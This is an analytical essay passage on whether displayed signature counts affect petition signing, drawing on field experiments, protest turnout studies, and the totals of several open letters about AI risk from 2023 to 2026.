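In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) tested whether undeserved early success leads to more success later. One of their tests used Change.org, a website where anyone can start a petition, which let them study people who sign for real and don't know they are in an experiment. The researchers added 12 signatures to a random half of 200 recent petitions.

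van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, report how that test turned out. Over the next two weeks, petitions with the added signatures gained another 2.32 on average, and the others gained 1.74. That is a third more, but with p = 0.079 the gap just missed the usual standard for significance, which is 0.05. The petitions were about all sorts of subjects and differed greatly in appeal, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

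For the 2016 study, the researchers wrote 400 petitions asking American states to tax the rich more heavily. Each of the 50 states had eight, covering four taxes and two styles of argument. Sixty students and staff at Stony Brook University who agreed with the petitions lent their names, and each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 of these signatures.

| Signatures at the start | Later signatures per petition, all signers | Later signatures per petition, excluding repeat signers |
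|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

Most of the later signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions. One person signed 321 of the 400, presumably without paying attention to how many others had signed. With these repeat signers included, the differences between the four groups could easily be chance (p = 0.356). Without them, signatures rise from each group to the next and the differences are significant (p = 0.026). Leaving out repeat signers makes sense, but the significant result depends on it.

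The design isolates the effect of the number well. On a normal petition, early signers may send the link to friends, and a popular petition may reach the website's front page. Here the first signers hadn't found the petition themselves and so had no audience of their own to share it with, and 59 signatures were far too few for the front page. Any extra signers must have responded to what they saw on the petition.

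### Tiny and large at the same time

Each row of the table covers 100 petitions. Excluding repeat signers, the petitions that started with 5 signatures attracted 47 people in total, and those that started with 59 attracted 81. The second group therefore had 5,400 more starting signatures and attracted 34 more people. The researchers estimated that about every 150 starting signatures brought in one extra signature, and concluded that the effect was too small to make much difference to a petition's success.

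In relative terms, though, 81 is 72 percent more than 47. An organiser would welcome that increase in signatures from changing one number on a page.

Which description applies to a letter with tens of thousands of names depends on assumptions that the experiment can't test. Suppose we try to predict what happened as the pause letter's displayed total rose from 1,200 to 33,705. The same data give three very different answers:

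- If every 159 names (5,400 divided by 34) bring in one more signer, however many people visit the page, the rise attracted about 200 extra signatures.
- If each visitor's chance of signing rises in a straight line with the total, visitors became about 27 times as likely to sign.
- If the chance of signing depends on how many times larger the total is, visitors became about twice as likely to sign.

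The figure of 200 is probably too low because it ignores the size of the audience. A petition that collects four signatures has very few readers, so even a strong influence on each of them adds only a fraction of a signature in total. The same influence on a hundred thousand readers would add thousands of signatures.

The 27-fold increase is impossible if even 4 percent of visitors were already signing when the page showed 1,200 names, since 27 times 4 percent is more than 100 percent. The twofold increase is possible, but it assumes that going from 5 names to 59 affects people the same way as going from 1,200 to 14,000. Going from 5 signatures to 59 makes a petition look active instead of abandoned. A letter with 1,200 signatures, including those of famous scientists, already looks active, so further signatures may have much less effect.

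Some evidence suggests that the effect levels off. Stony Brook University's *Study shows success breeds success* reports that in the 2014 experiments, a larger early success didn't lead to more later success than a smaller one. That finding covers the experiments as a group, however, and the petitions in the 2016 study gained more from 59 signatures than from 23.

### A counter with nearly 200,000 names

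One test used a number close to the totals of the AI letters. NextAfter, a fundraising consultancy, ran it between August and October 2015 for Online for Life, an American anti-abortion group, and described it in *How a single social proof indicator affects name conversion*. The group had been collecting names for a "Pro-Life Declaration" for over a year. Some visitors saw its usual sign-up page, and others saw the same page with a counter in the corner showing nearly 200,000 names.

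Of the visitors who saw the counter, 62.0 percent signed, compared with 57.2 percent of those who did not. With a sample of 8,811 visitors, this 4.8-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

This gain is almost as large as the gain Margetts and colleagues found for totals above a million, and it is consistent with their data for middle-sized totals. Together, the two results suggest that showing a total in the hundreds of thousands can make people more likely to sign, and that a million is not a special threshold.

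NextAfter is a weaker source than a journal article. Its page doesn't explain how it assigned visitors to the two versions, and the firm advises charities on web design, so it benefits from reports that small design changes work. More than half the visitors signed even without a counter, so most of them had probably arrived ready to support the cause. A journalist or a curious critic opening the pause letter would be harder to persuade.

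The firm also published evidence that showing support may not raise sign-ups. NextAfter's *How removing branding and social proof to simplify a petition* reports a test with 15,135 visitors in which the firm removed both the organisation's logo and the evidence of other people's support from the top of a petition. Email sign-ups rose slightly, by 2.8 percent, while the rate at which people then donated fell by 65.7 percent. Removing the logo may have caused either result, because the firm changed both things at once. But if evidence of support reliably raised sign-ups by 8 percent, as the counter on the declaration did, removing it should have lowered them, unless the logo had been putting people off.

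The two sources also report different results for donations. In the 2011 experiment, large totals affected signing but not donations. NextAfter's visitors donated much less without the logo and the evidence of support, although slightly more of them signed up. Perhaps the missing logo made them doubt where their money would go.

### Trending petitions on the British site

In March 2012 the British government's petition site, the one with the hourly records, began listing "trending" petitions on its homepage. These were the six that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. Each petition's page already showed its total, but now visitors to the homepage could immediately see which petitions were popular.

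Officials expected the list to bring in more signatures. Hale, John and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data*, compared daily signatures in the ten months before the change and the twelve months after it, and found no significant effect on the total number of signatures.

A later analysis, *How digital design shapes political participation* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2018), fitted straight lines to the site's running total for the first half of 2012. The average fell from 11,846 signatures a day to 7,308 at about the time the list appeared. The list probably didn't cause the fall, since the site was losing its novelty and people were starting fewer petitions. The timing of the fall shifted when the researchers used different start and end dates, but overall signing didn't increase in any version of the analysis.

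People did change which petitions they signed. Popular petitions gained signatures that would otherwise have gone to less popular ones. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every petition gets the same number of signatures and close to 1 if one petition gets nearly all of them, rose from 0.85 to 0.92.

Hale and colleagues attributed this to "aimless petitioners", people who come to the site looking for something to sign. Only about 3.5 percent of visits began on the homepage, but the researchers estimated that about 40 percent of active sessions passed through it. They calculated that if everyone in those sessions had followed the list, the Gini coefficient would have risen by 0.06. They concluded that the list influenced almost everyone who saw it.

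That conclusion is too strong. The coefficient rose by 0.07, slightly more than the calculated maximum, so either the calculation is too rough or something besides the list was concentrating signatures. The visitor figures also come from a later period than the signature data.

People may also have been clicking on whatever was easiest to find rather than responding to the totals. The petition at the top of the list gained between 3.8 and 11.3 more signatures an hour than the one in second place, after the researchers allowed for how fast each had been growing. Moving from fourth place to third helped a little, but moving from third to second made no significant difference. The list had two columns, with first, third and fifth place on the left, where people tend to look. This pattern suggests that visitors weren't responding only to popularity.

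The pause letter was the only petition on its page, so its total couldn't draw visitors away from others listed beside it. By October 2026, though, people worried about AI had several statements to choose from. A large total on one might then have drawn signers from another without increasing the number of people who signed at least one.

### Requests and lucky breaks

Other field experiments suggest that how people hear about a petition matters more. In *When Treatments Are Tweets*, Coppock, Guess and Ternovski (2016) report two experiments with the Twitter followers of a campaign group. Private messages asking followers to sign a petition greatly increased support for it, but public tweets had no effect. In the second experiment, the researchers got some followers to tweet the link, which made those people's followers more likely to sign.

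FLI recruited the pause letter's launch signatories privately, by personally contacting hundreds of researchers and people in the industry. Its posts on X announcing the latest total were public, like the tweets that had no effect, but they may have worked better because newspapers could repeat the number to a far larger audience.

Luck also plays a large part. In *A Field-Experimental Study of Emergent Mobilization in Online Collective Action*, Gonzalez Vaillant, Tyagi and colleagues (2015) ran similar campaigns on Change.org, controlling the organisers' strategies and the number of initial signatures. The final totals still differed enormously. Petitions that seemed to have stalled suddenly started growing again, and recent growth predicted later growth only in the short run.

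Gonzalez Vaillant and colleagues call the cause "accidental activation", in which someone the organisers hadn't planned to recruit starts recruiting others and the petition grows rapidly. If petitions grew mainly because people saw the total, those with the same early support should have ended with much more similar totals, and those that fell behind should rarely have recovered.

The YouTubers who promoted the 2025 superintelligence statement may have been recruiters of this kind. A large total could still have helped indirectly, by persuading a YouTuber that the statement was worth a video. None of the experiments measured whether people who saw the total went on to recruit others.

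### What early signers said

Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, asked some of the pause letter's earliest signers why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signers in person. Most of their contacts came from the first hundred signers with public email addresses, and the rest were early signers connected with MIT.

One signer, Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, mentioned the count but dismissed it, saying that "a thousand signatures won't make a difference" and that regulators would. He signed to draw attention to the risks. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, thought the letter was the only way to get so much attention from the press and regulators.

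The signatories' names mattered more than the total. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he signed because "given the main signatories", it could have an impact on the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with almost every line but valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

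Many signers seem to have put up with the wording. One didn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that he had weighed it up. But a few liked the central request, including Peter Reiner, a University of British Columbia professor who thought it would be wise to give everyone a chance to breathe.

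We can't learn much from these interviews about the effect of the displayed total, because FLI had approached the early signers before the letter was public. FLI may have told them who else was signing, but they had no public counter to see. People who signed in April or May 2023, after seeing thousands of names on the page, would be much better to interview.

Struckman and Kupiec's questionnaire asked how people had heard of the letter, what made them decide to sign and what they hoped to achieve, but it didn't ask about the number of signatures. Someone who had found the number reassuring might not have thought to mention it.

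Even with later signers and a direct question, 37 answers would be too few to show whether the total made people sign. If the largest effect from the 2011 experiment applied to the letter, about 5 of every 67 signers would have signed because of the total. That is about three people in a group of 37, and they might not realise that the number had influenced them. Most would probably say, truthfully, that they agreed with the letter.

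### Why others declined

People who refused to sign had more to say about the wording. On an internet forum where AI safety researchers and others discussed the pause letter in its first days, one commenter wouldn't sign because the letter called for shared protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The commenter didn't believe anyone could write such protocols in six months, and feared that signing would hurt their credibility later. Another reader pointed out that the letter asked for a pause of *at least* six months. The commenter conceded the point, but was still uneasy about how much the letter relied on governments and wanted to sleep on the decision.

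A visible total could sway someone who comes back the next day and finds hundreds of new names. On the pause letter, though, a returning visitor would have seen the total rise by only about a hundred, because FLI was holding so many signatures back.

Another commenter declined to sign because a halt to training larger models might push companies to look for new methods, which could bring dangerous AI closer. This person didn't blame those who signed and saw some value in sending a message, but thought the likely harm outweighed that value.

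Commenters often discussed who had signed, sometimes as a reason to dislike the letter. One suspected that many signatories had signed only because OpenAI was beating them. Another had expected Elon Musk's involvement to put some readers off. Several complained about the false signatures, and one thought that accepting unchecked names would make the hostile reaction worse. But another commenter thought the real benefit would be a headline that industry leaders agreed, whether or not a pause followed.

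None of these people gave the number of signatures as a reason for or against signing. But people who argue about AI on a specialist forum have usually formed an opinion already, so we would expect a signature counter to sway them less than other people.

In the 2011 experiment, participants who already agreed with a petition had about 6.6 times the odds of being willing to sign it, whereas seeing a total above a million multiplied the odds by only about 1.3. Most members of the public who saw the letters had probably thought far less about AI than these commenters had, so the count could have influenced them more, but hardly any of them recorded why they did or didn't sign.

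## Whether a stalled total marks a limit on support

A signature total can stop rising while many supporters have yet to sign. The counter may have stopped working, new people may no longer be finding the letter, or most people who agree with it may not bother to sign. A sceptic can conclude that everyone willing to sign has done so only if none of these is the case.

The easiest condition to check is that the counter is still being updated. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had almost certainly stopped updating the total on its superintelligence statement by June 2026, so we can't infer anything about support from that plateau.

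The pause letter's total did level off, but probably few new people were finding the letter by then, because newspapers had turned to other stories and FLI had stopped asking its readers to sign. A slowdown can be misleading. The 2025 statement seemed close to its limit at the end of October, but about 55,000 more people signed it in November.

Website traffic could show whether a letter's total stalled because few new people were reading it or because few of its new readers supported it. Suppose 10,000 new visitors open the letter's page in its first week and 2,000 sign. If only 50 new visitors come in a later week and 10 sign, the total has slowed for lack of readers, since one in five still signs. If 10,000 come and only 10 sign, it has slowed for lack of support. Real traffic would be harder to interpret, because some later visitors, such as people looking up an old letter for an essay,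 were never likely to sign. But if the share of visitors who sign collapsed while visits held up, that would be good evidence of a limit on support.

People who agree with a letter may still leave it unsigned because they doubt that petitions work, dislike giving out an email address, or think the letter has enough names already. Readers can't tell these people apart from opponents by looking at the signature total.

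### Two letters that stopped near 34,000

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 34,378 signatures on its open letters page for a letter from AI and robotics researchers about autonomous weapons, which it dates to February 2016. The pause letter's highest recorded total is 33,705, 2 percent lower. Before October 2025, someone could reasonably have guessed that FLI had a loyal audience of about 34,000 people, and that its most popular letters stopped growing once that whole audience had signed.

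The other totals on the page make the match look like a coincidence. FLI's letter on research priorities has 11,251 signatures, its Asilomar principles for AI have 5,720, and an appeal to world leaders about existential threats has 2,672. The most useful comparison is a 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, which has 5,218 signatures and the same subject as the letter with 34,378. If FLI had a loyal audience of 34,000, the pledge should have drawn more signatures, unless most of those people felt they had already made the point. With this many totals, two are quite likely to be close.

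The match also depends on the date of the comparison. After the unexplained drop in 2026, the pause letter's total is 7 percent below the weapons letter's. Many submissions were also never included in the pause letter's total, so it reflects FLI's checks as well as the number of people who wanted to sign.

The 2025 statement then collected about four times as many signatures as either letter. This refutes the idea that FLI can't reach more than about 34,000 signers. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that the pause letter ran out of people willing to back a six-month pause, because so much else had changed:

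- The 2025 statement has no deadline, so it didn't go out of date.
- FLI's newsletter had about 25,000 subscribers in March 2023 and more than 60,000 in October 2025.
- YouTubers promoted the 2025 statement, and the campaign group Ekō collected signatures for it.
- The public had lived with AI chatbots for another two and a half years.

The famous signers were different too. According to the FAQ *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support the pause letter. The 2025 list included Prince Harry and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes Bannon and Beck as part of an attempt to appeal to Donald Trump's supporters. If that appeal worked, some of the extra signatures came from people who would have ignored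 a letter signed by Musk and a group of professors.

A prohibition asks for more than a six-month pause and so might attract fewer signers, but the 2025 statement's prohibition is conditional, and signers could read it mildly. Stuart Russell, who signed both, said the 2025 statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

FLI could test the idea of a fixed audience by counting the people who signed both of its earlier letters. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For two letters, the estimate is

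audience ≈ (signers of letter A × signers of letter B) ÷ signers of both

If the audience were only about 34,000 people, nearly all of the pause letter's current 31,810 signers would also have signed the weapons letter. If 10,000 had signed both, the estimated audience would be about 109,000. The true number would probably be higher, because the formula assumes that signing one letter doesn't make a person more likely to sign the other, and some people are inclined to sign open letters in general. The audience had also changed in the seven years between the letters. Still, an overlap of a few thousand would rule out a fixed group of 34,000.

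### What 64 percent in a poll implies

The 64 percent in FLI's 2025 poll came from a sample of 2,000 American adults, so the sampling error is about 2 points either way. The 64 percent includes both people who said developers should never build superhuman AI and people who wanted proof of safety first. Sixty-four percent of American adults is roughly 170 million people. Even if all 134,015 signers were American, only about one in 1,270 of those who agree would have signed.

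So the total can't be a ceiling on agreement unless the poll is wrong by a factor of hundreds. It could still be a ceiling on the number of people who would sign. Very different levels of agreement can produce nearly the same total. If 2.1 million people saw the form, 64 percent of them agreed with it, and one in ten of those who agreed signed, the statement would get about 134,000 signatures. If 2.7 million people saw it, 10 percent agreed, and half of those who agreed signed, it would get 135,000.

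The poll also has problems, because FLI paid for it in support of a campaign and respondents can easily favour safety when agreeing requires nothing of them. The 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cited is independent of FLI and also found widespread worry, but it can't confirm the 64 percent because it didn't ask respondents to choose whether to prohibit anything. A better check would be a poll by someone with no stake in the answer that also presented respondents with the possible drawbacks of a prohibition.

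FLI's president, Max Tegmark, stretched the results further. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent who supported the status quo from 100, which counts everyone who was unsure as agreeing with him. Twelve percent of respondents opposed strong regulation of AI, so his figure also includes at least 7 percent who opposed it but didn't support the status quo.

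Signers are a poor sample of the people who agree with a letter. They had to come across the form, so they are more likely than other supporters to subscribe to FLI's newsletter, watch videos about AI or follow one of the famous signatories. Turning Point USA's article may have brought in some conservatives whom FLI wouldn't normally reach, but how many signed would depend on who happened to write about the statement. Signing also selects for strong feelings, since someone mildly in favour of a prohibition will say so to a pollster but may not fill in a form.

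Some campaigners already distinguish the poll from the signature total. Greg Colbourn, commenting on the forum announcement of the Future of Life Institute statement, quoted the poll and said the task was to "mobilise a critical mass of that majority". He assumed the majority already agreed and wanted signatures to turn that agreement into pressure, so on that view a stalled total is a failure of organising.

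### A march that drew fewer people when they expected a crowd

A high total could attract signers, make no difference, or put people off. Economists call two people's actions strategic complements if one person taking part makes the other more likely to join in, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other less likely to. The actions of Granovetter's rioters, who wait for a crowd, are complements. Participation is a substitute for someone who stays at home because plenty of others are going.

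In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested which description fits a real protest, the march that opponents of Hong Kong's government held every year on 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and what share of the other students surveyed planned to, with a bonus paid for accurate guesses. About 17 percent planned to march, but the guesses varied widely.

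The day before the march, the researchers reminded a random two thirds of the students of their guesses and told them the true figure, 17 percent. Two weeks later they asked all the students whether they had marched. In all, 1,234 students completed the experiment.

The figure raised expectations of turnout by about 4.5 percentage points among students who had guessed too low and lowered them by about 9.5 points among those who had guessed too high. The low guessers then marched less and the high guessers more, the opposite of what we would expect if people like to join a crowd.

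| Student's original guess | Saw the true figure? | Students | Marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 17 percent | no | 288 | 10 (3.5 percent) |
| below 17 percent | yes | 585 | 8 (1.4 percent) |
| above 17 percent | no | 113 | 1 (0.9 percent) |
| above 17 percent | yes | 248 | 18 (7.3 percent) |

(The numbers of marchers follow from the percentages and group sizes that Cantoni and colleagues report.)

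Learning that more people planned to march than expected cut turnout by 2.1 percentage points, and learning that fewer did raised it by 6.4 points. Across both groups, turnout moved an average of 2.7 points in the opposite direction to the change in expectations. The 2.1-point drop is the weaker result, significant only at the 10 percent level. Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

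Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons. A march needs enough people to put pressure on the government, and a student who thinks it already has enough can stay at home. Students also believed that a bigger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, although they thought it was more likely to succeed too. Going to a small march also proves a student's commitment better than going to a large one. Some students learned that turnout would be lower than they had expected, and those of them who marched had friends with more extreme political views than other marchers did.

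*Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, by Hager, Hensel and colleagues, reports a mixed result from Germany. The researchers used Facebook adverts to recruit 1,464 people before two rallies by the right-wing party AfD and the left-leaning counterprotests against them, in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. The participants were experienced activists who had been to five protests on average. The researchers randomly showed them either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout.

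As in Hong Kong, a high forecast for their own side made right-wing respondents less willing to protest, by 0.15 standard deviations, but it made left-leaning respondents more willing, by 0.17. Photos that respondents sent from the Berlin protest supported the finding for the left. Hager and colleagues think the difference came from social rewards. The left-leaning respondents had closer ties to their movement and enjoyed its protests more, and they could expect most Germans to approve of a large turnout.

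### From the street to a web form

Signing a letter takes about a minute, whereas marching took an afternoon in the heat and, in Hong Kong, carried some risk of tear gas or arrest. A larger total doesn't make a crackdown on signers more likely, and there is no music to draw people to sign. The strongest influences in both protest studies therefore don't apply to the letters.

Free-riding could still matter, since a visitor who sees 134,000 names may decide that the letter doesn't need hers. But signing is so easy that leaving it to others saves her very little time, whereas skipping a march would save her an afternoon. The wish to prove commitment may matter more for a list of experts, because being one of 350 names on CAIS's extinction statement distinguishes a professor in a way that being one of 134,000 doesn't.

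The petition experiments are more like the AI letters, and they suggest that large totals don't put most people off. Sign-ups rose by about 5 points when people saw large totals. The British petitions that slowed after reaching their official targets may be an exception.

But averages can hide opposite reactions. In Hong Kong, students who saw the true figure were only slightly more likely to march than those who didn't (3.1 percent compared with 2.7 percent). The effect appears only when students who had guessed too low are separated from those who had guessed too high. None of the petition experiments recorded what totals people expected to see, so a small average effect could combine some visitors whom the number reassured with others whom it made complacent.

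If complacency is common, a letter can stall because its supporters think it already has enough signatures. Suppose a million people agree with a letter, but each will sign only while the total is below the number they think it needs. If the highest of those numbers is 200,000, the total can't pass 200,000 however many people see the form, and at least 800,000 supporters will never sign. The plateau would then reflect how many signatures people think the letter needs, rather than how many people support it.

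### A letter with a known number of possible signers

Nobody knows how many people could have signed the pause letter if they had heard of it. For *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026, the number is easier to estimate, because only employees of the leading AI companies could sign.

The letter came out on 28 July with more than 1,100 names, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. That evening, a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), had 1,134. The letter's own page, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), displayed 1,171 on 29 July. The latest exact dated count is 1,324, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on 2 August.

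The total therefore grew by 190 names, or 17 percent, in five days, and about 86 percent of the names on 2 August were there on launch day. The 2025 superintelligence statement had less than 1 percent of its later total at launch, but its organisers couldn't have invited most of its eventual signers in advance. Organisers inside a few companies can come much closer to inviting all of theirs.

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a calculation by the AI researcher Andrew Trask. Trask searched the letter's page for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

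| Company | Signers on 28 July | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 percent |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 percent |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2 percent |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles go out of date and the employee totals include sales staff and lawyers as well as researchers. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so that figure presumably covers only DeepMind, but some of the signers may work elsewhere in Google.

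If the total stayed at 1,324, it would equal at most 5 percent of the three companies' staff, and somewhat less after removing signers from Meta and smaller firms. Poor publicity would be a weak explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, newspapers covered it, and hundreds of colleagues had signed. Most employees had probably heard of it within days. A plateau here would therefore be much better evidence of a limit on willingness to sign than the pause letter's plateau is.

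A stalled total still wouldn't show that 95 percent of the staff disagreed. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signers, 267 of 1,134, kept their names off the public list, so some people worried about being identified. Others may have been too worried to sign even anonymously. Complacency may also have kept people from signing. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders had signed, so an engineer there might well have thought that her own name would add nothing.

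In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the company's board resigned. Only about 70 people were left to sign, so the total had to stop growing soon. Because about 90 percent of employees had already signed, treating a stalled total as the limit of support requires hardly any further assumptions in this case.

When the group of possible signers is known, researchers can also ask the people who didn't sign. They could pick 200 Anthropic employees at random and ask whether they had seen the letter, whether they agreed with it and why they had or hadn't signed. The answers would separate reach, agreement and willingness to sign. For a letter open to anyone, a pollster would have to question thousands of people to find even a few who had seen the form.

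### How people have used the totals in argument

Supporters of *Pacing the Frontier* treated its total as significant in itself. thezvi wrote that the letter had made him more hopeful, partly because it showed that such a request could get this much support. Nolan reported that Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune it was "striking" that so many staff from rival companies agreed, and called it a strong consensus. About 4 percent of staff signed, so "consensus" is too strong for the companies as a whole, though it may be fair for the senior researchers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, was more careful and said that they didn't want a pause.

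Critics who want stricter limits on AI objected to what the letter said. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it was still "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi also wanted stronger wording, but thought the organisers had got about as much as they could without losing important signers. If he is right, the organisers' choice of wording partly limited how many people would sign, and the total can't be compared with that of a letter asking for a ban.

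Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* was sceptical for a different reason. Its subheading mentioned a thousand workers, but the article called the petition a gesture that the signers "must know is futile", given how the American government had handled AI. That objection would apply equally to a petition with ten thousand names. Critics of the pause letter had mostly attacked its wording and the false names on its list. They could hardly have criticised a stalled total in the first weeks, because the number was still rising.

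Supporters and reporters quoted the 2025 statement's running total while it was rising, and Gizmodo added "and counting" to its figure. The Center for AI Safety emphasized the variety of signatories more than their number, calling them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

By September 2026, at least one prominent appeal cited the statement without giving its signature total. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, used the statement as evidence of political momentum behind a ban. He had good reason to mention a six-figure total, but instead he named Bannon, the former military chief Mike Mullen and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice to show that support crossed party lines. A politician worried about her own party's voters would probably find that more persuasive than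 134,015 names from anywhere in the world.

Team Human, the creators' campaign of October 2026, advertises their 300 million subscribers above its sign-up form, where FLI would have put a signature count. The form asks for a postcode so that the organisers can send each American signature to the signer's representative. A member of Congress could then see how many constituents had signed, which neither of FLI's counters shows.
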